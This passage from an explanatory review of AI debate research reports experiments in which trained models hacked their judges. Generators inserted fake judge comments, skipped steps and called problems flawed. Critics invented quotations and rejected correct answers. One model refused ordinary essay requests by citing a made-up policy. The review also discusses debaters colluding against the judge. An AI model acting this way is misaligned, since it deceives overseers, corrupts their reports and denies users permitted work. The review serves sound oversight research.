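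The theory is still changing. The first version of the paper, from June 2025, had an error in its main theorem, which the authors corrected in July 2026 by redefining stability. The paper's equilibrium also assumes that Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob then adapts to it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol in which honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists better protocols among its open research problems because it considers all the earlier ones insufficient in some way.

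### A first attempt to train a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models on this protocol. They started both the prover and the estimator from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, and trained them separately. The debates were about reading-comprehension questions, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash ruled on the last subclaims. They updated the estimator after every batch of debates, using the rulings to correct its probabilities, and updated the prover after every fifth batch.

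Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better.

Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's assumptions fail when the debaters are trained language models: the estimator's probabilities aren't reliable, the decompositions aren't stable, the prover doesn't find its best response, and the rulings are noisy. They attribute these failures to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, not to scale.

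Their experiment can't establish that last point. Training barely changed the prover, which received only about 20 updates in 100 batches, with a penalty for departing from the original model. In a sample debate, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage, which suggests that it was too weak for the task. Guan and Hou list the small models and shallow debates as limitations. They did not test obfuscated arguments, and they say that their results do not refute the theory. They do show that writing the right incentives into a reward does not guarantee that a model will learn from them.

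### Training against a frozen judge

Researchers at Google DeepMind trained much more capable models on a simpler game. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the generator and the critic are the same model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with different instructions. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays frozen during training. ("RLAIF" stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.)

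The tasks were competition mathematics problems similar to AIME. The judge could solve about 67% of them itself. The generator started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was supervising a stronger one. The researchers compared three formats, named after Alice (the generator) and Bob (the critic):

- **A:** The generator writes a solution, and the judge rules on it.
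- **AB:** The critic responds to the solution before the judge rules.
- **ABA:** The generator also answers the critic with a rebuttal.

The judge votes eight times on each exchange. The generator's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. The judge sees the written solution and critique but not the models' private reasoning. For comparison, the researchers also trained a generator with rewards based on the true answers.

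| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone (A) | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique (AB) | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Training with true answers raised the peak by 4.7 points over training with the judge alone, and training with debate raised it by 2.1 points, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap.

That percentage is less certain than the ranking. The researchers ran the solo format three times and debate four times, but trained with true answers only once. Debate would have recovered 57% of the gap if that one run had peaked a point lower, and 37% if it had peaked a point higher. They estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher than the solo peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

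After peaking, the solo generator's accuracy fell as training continued, while accuracy under debate stayed near its peak. This difference matters because developers who have no true answers to check against can't tell when accuracy peaks, so they can't stop training at the right moment.

### How the solo generator exploited the judge

The researchers detected judge hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well the judge's rulings match the truth. It is 1 when every ruling is right and about 0 when the rulings are no better than chance. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is then 0.63. If the judge later accepts 69 of the right answers and 25 of the wrong ones, the generator's average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.94, but the coefficient drops to 0.29. In the solo runs, rewards likewise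 rose while the judge's rulings became less reliable.

The generator learned to insert comments into its solutions that were made to look like remarks by the judge or the critic. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. It also used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

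When the researchers trained on a fifth of the problems, the generator rewarded with true answers did much better on the training problems than on new ones, but generators rewarded by the judge earned similar rewards on both. This may be because a trick that fools a judge can work on almost any question, while a mathematical method helps with only some. A few questions on which a judge is easy to fool could therefore teach a generator tricks that it uses on every question.

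With a critic present, the generator did not learn to impersonate the judge, but it still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which often persuaded the judge. It also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, for example over whether the numbers had to be real.

These habits developed even though the critic's usual instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded, because it received more reward when the judge ruled against the generator. Reward also overrode the generator's instructions. When the researchers told it to give wrong answers, it eventually ignored them and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. They consider this a mild test, since a model with a learned tendency to deceive might be harder to correct than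 one that has only been told to deceive.

Slower learning may explain part of debate's advantage. To keep training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of the solo rate, and only about half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. The debating generator therefore had much less opportunity to learn to fool the judge by the same point in training. A solo run with the same reduced training would show how much of the protection came from the critic.

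Simpler ways to protect the judge did not work. When the judge compared two solutions instead of ruling on one, the generator learned to exploit it faster. Requiring short numbered steps lowered the peak and made the decline steeper. Preliminary debates with a fixed critic did no better than solo training, which suggests that the critic has to adapt along with the generator.

### When a rebuttal helps during training

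Without training, rebuttals made little difference to the judges that Elasky and colleagues tested. The Google DeepMind team also found no advantage for ABA over AB in preliminary runs with the standard judge, whose rulings were already fairly reliable.

They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its evaluations to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. This made the differences between the formats clearer. The judge's rulings stayed most reliable with ABA, then AB, then A, and the generator's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, the generator trained with the weakened judge came close to AB's accuracy with the standard judge.

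The behavior of the weakened judge's critic suggests why. In AB, the critic relied on bluffs, such as inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem, and these easily swayed the judge. In ABA, the generator could expose a false quotation before the ruling. The judge also paid more attention to the mathematics in its evaluations when there was a rebuttal.

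The generator's rebuttals fell short of honest argument, as it learned to use bold type and capital letters and to accuse the critic. The researchers find the improvement in the first solutions encouraging but had hoped for better later turns. In a blog post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they explain that these turns matter less in practice because only the generator's first answer would reach users. The critic can even argue dishonestly, as long as the generator learns to give correct answers.

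### Why critics came to dominate

A dishonest critic becomes a problem when the judge believes it regardless of the answer. In preliminary runs without word limits, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long responses, and the generator's accuracy collapsed.

This can happen because the generator learns by comparing the rewards for different attempts. If the critic wins every vote, r is 0 for right and wrong answers alike, so the generator has nothing to learn from. The critic also has an advantage in AB because it can tailor its objection to the solution, while the generator has to write a solution that will withstand any objection.

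The researchers restored the balance by limiting critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing longer ones. They did not limit private reasoning. All three limits gave similar training results, though critics with 150 words were more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The team now thinks judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

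The limits also restrict honest critics, who can point out a wrong calculation in 100 words but may not be able to explain a subtle mistake. The judge also has to rule on the final answer rather than the reasoning. A flawed step doesn't prove the answer is wrong, so the judge may still have to solve the problem itself. In the 2018 theory, by contrast, each challenge leads to a smaller question, and checking the last one settles the dispute.

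Another experiment shows that a critic can recognise a wrong answer and still fail to convince the judge. The researchers froze the generator and used true answers to train critics. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so, but one rewarded for leading the judge to the correct ruling improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's rulings were noisy or rarely changed.

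### A critic that learned to invent flaws

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time. Their generator and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was either the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B or the Qwen model itself. The problems came from MATH, an older and easier set of competition questions. With the weaker judge, debate raised the generator's accuracy more than solo training did, but less than training with true answers did.

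However, the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional terms, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In a four-turn version, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the last turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

The generator could still improve because its training depended on differences between rewards. Wells and colleagues compared eight attempts at the same question and reinforced those that scored above the average. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. It rejects most right answers, but a right answer still receives a higher reward on average than a wrong one. A hostile critic stops the generator from learning only when this difference disappears.

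*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes the different outcomes mainly to task difficulty. Qwen could already solve most of the MATH problems, so Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. An easy test could also encourage false objections, because the critic can seldom earn a reward by pointing out a real mistake if nearly every answer is right.

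Task difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the Google DeepMind critic also exploited the judge on harder problems until the researchers limited its word count. Length limits may therefore matter more than difficulty. A 768-token response can be several times as long as a 150-word critique, so it leaves far more room for rhetoric.

False rejections still rose when Qwen, a stronger judge, was used, but more slowly. Having the last word can't fully explain the critic's false objections, because the critic also speaks last in AB, where the standard judge performed well. Having the last word did make the change of sides in the four-turn debates possible.

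Despite their different headline results, both experiments found that debate improved the generator and that critics learned to mislead the judge when the rules allowed it. The comparison can't isolate what caused the different results because the models, judges, tasks and limits all varied, and because Wells and colleagues based their main results on one run of each format. Limiting their critic to 100 words would be an inexpensive test.

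Wells and colleagues suggest penalising the critic when the generator shows that an objection is false, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. Either change would help against the tactics they observed, but the critic would still be rewarded for rejections and might find other tactics.

### Judges that reason

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea that a judge is harder to fool if it reasons at length before it rules. They used general requests, such as writing tasks, that have no answer key. They treated the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for the truth and trained smaller judges to reproduce them. These judges then supplied the reward for training other models, with no critic involved.

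Models trained by non-reasoning judges earned near-perfect scores from those judges but eventually scored poorly with gpt-oss-120b. Models trained by reasoning judges scored highly with both their own judges and gpt-oss-120b, but these scores no longer looked like a success once the researchers read the responses.

One of these models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse ordinary requests. When asked for an essay about habits that lead to success, it replied that a policy forbade it to write essays. It then added a marker to suggest that its response had ended, praised the refusal as correct, and invented a policy that prohibited the request. Liu and colleagues found the same strategy in all 100 responses they inspected. gpt-oss-120b still gave the responses high scores after they rewrote its instructions several times to warn it about the trick.

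The strategy also fooled a judge not used in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, the model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A second version, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8%.

Testing the judges beforehand would not have revealed the danger. On a fixed set of responses, a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more often than did the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge used to train the Llama model. Such a test covers responses that models produce now, but training can lead them to produce others that nobody thought to include.

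A critic could probably have shown the judge that the policy was invented, because the user's request mentioned no such rule. Liu and colleagues did not include a critic, so their results show how badly a reasoning judge can fail on its own, but not whether debate would prevent that failure.

Some apparent judge hacking comes from a faulty experiment. An earlier study reported that training on evaluators' approval taught models to mislead people. The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* re-examines the part in which a model answered questions about stories. The stories were cut so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, so the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly but could still learn to sound convincing. With a newer model and minor fixes, the hacking disappeared, though the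 model still learned very little.

### Tasks without checkable answers

Debate training would be most useful for tasks whose results no program can check, such as open-ended research, summaries of long documents and questions of judgment. The successful training runs all used mathematics, because the researchers needed known correct answers to tell whether debate had worked. On a mathematics problem, the judge can check a calculation or attempt its own solution. A judge deciding whether a research plan is promising has less to check, and may find it harder to distinguish a persuasive argument from a sound one.

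Success is also harder to measure on such tasks. The Google DeepMind team suggests training small models on them and using a stronger judge, kept out of the training, as a substitute for ground truth. But a stronger judge can also be fooled, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where the same tricks worked on the training judge and two stronger models. It would be safer to also have people read a sample of the answers, which is how Liu and colleagues discovered the invented policies.

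Human judges have done better with debate than with consultancy in at least one setting. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an experiment in which experienced human debaters argued about a story that the judges could not read. But the debaters were people who knew something the judges didn't, so the result is weak evidence of how people would judge a trained model more capable than they are.

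The theory has untested requirements. According to the summary of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a debate protocol also needs a solution to obfuscated arguments, reliable human input and some guarantee that training explores enough possible behaviors. The mathematics experiments had short exchanges in which the judge could read the whole solution, so they did not test whether a debater could hide a flaw in an argument too large to inspect.

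Debate also depends on both models trying to win. If the generator and the critic already shared an unintended goal, they could cooperate to fool the judge. The Google DeepMind researchers hope to avoid this by starting with models that do not collude and training them so that neither gains from cooperating. Their experiments do not test whether this would work, because the models they told to mislead the judge still gained from defeating each other.
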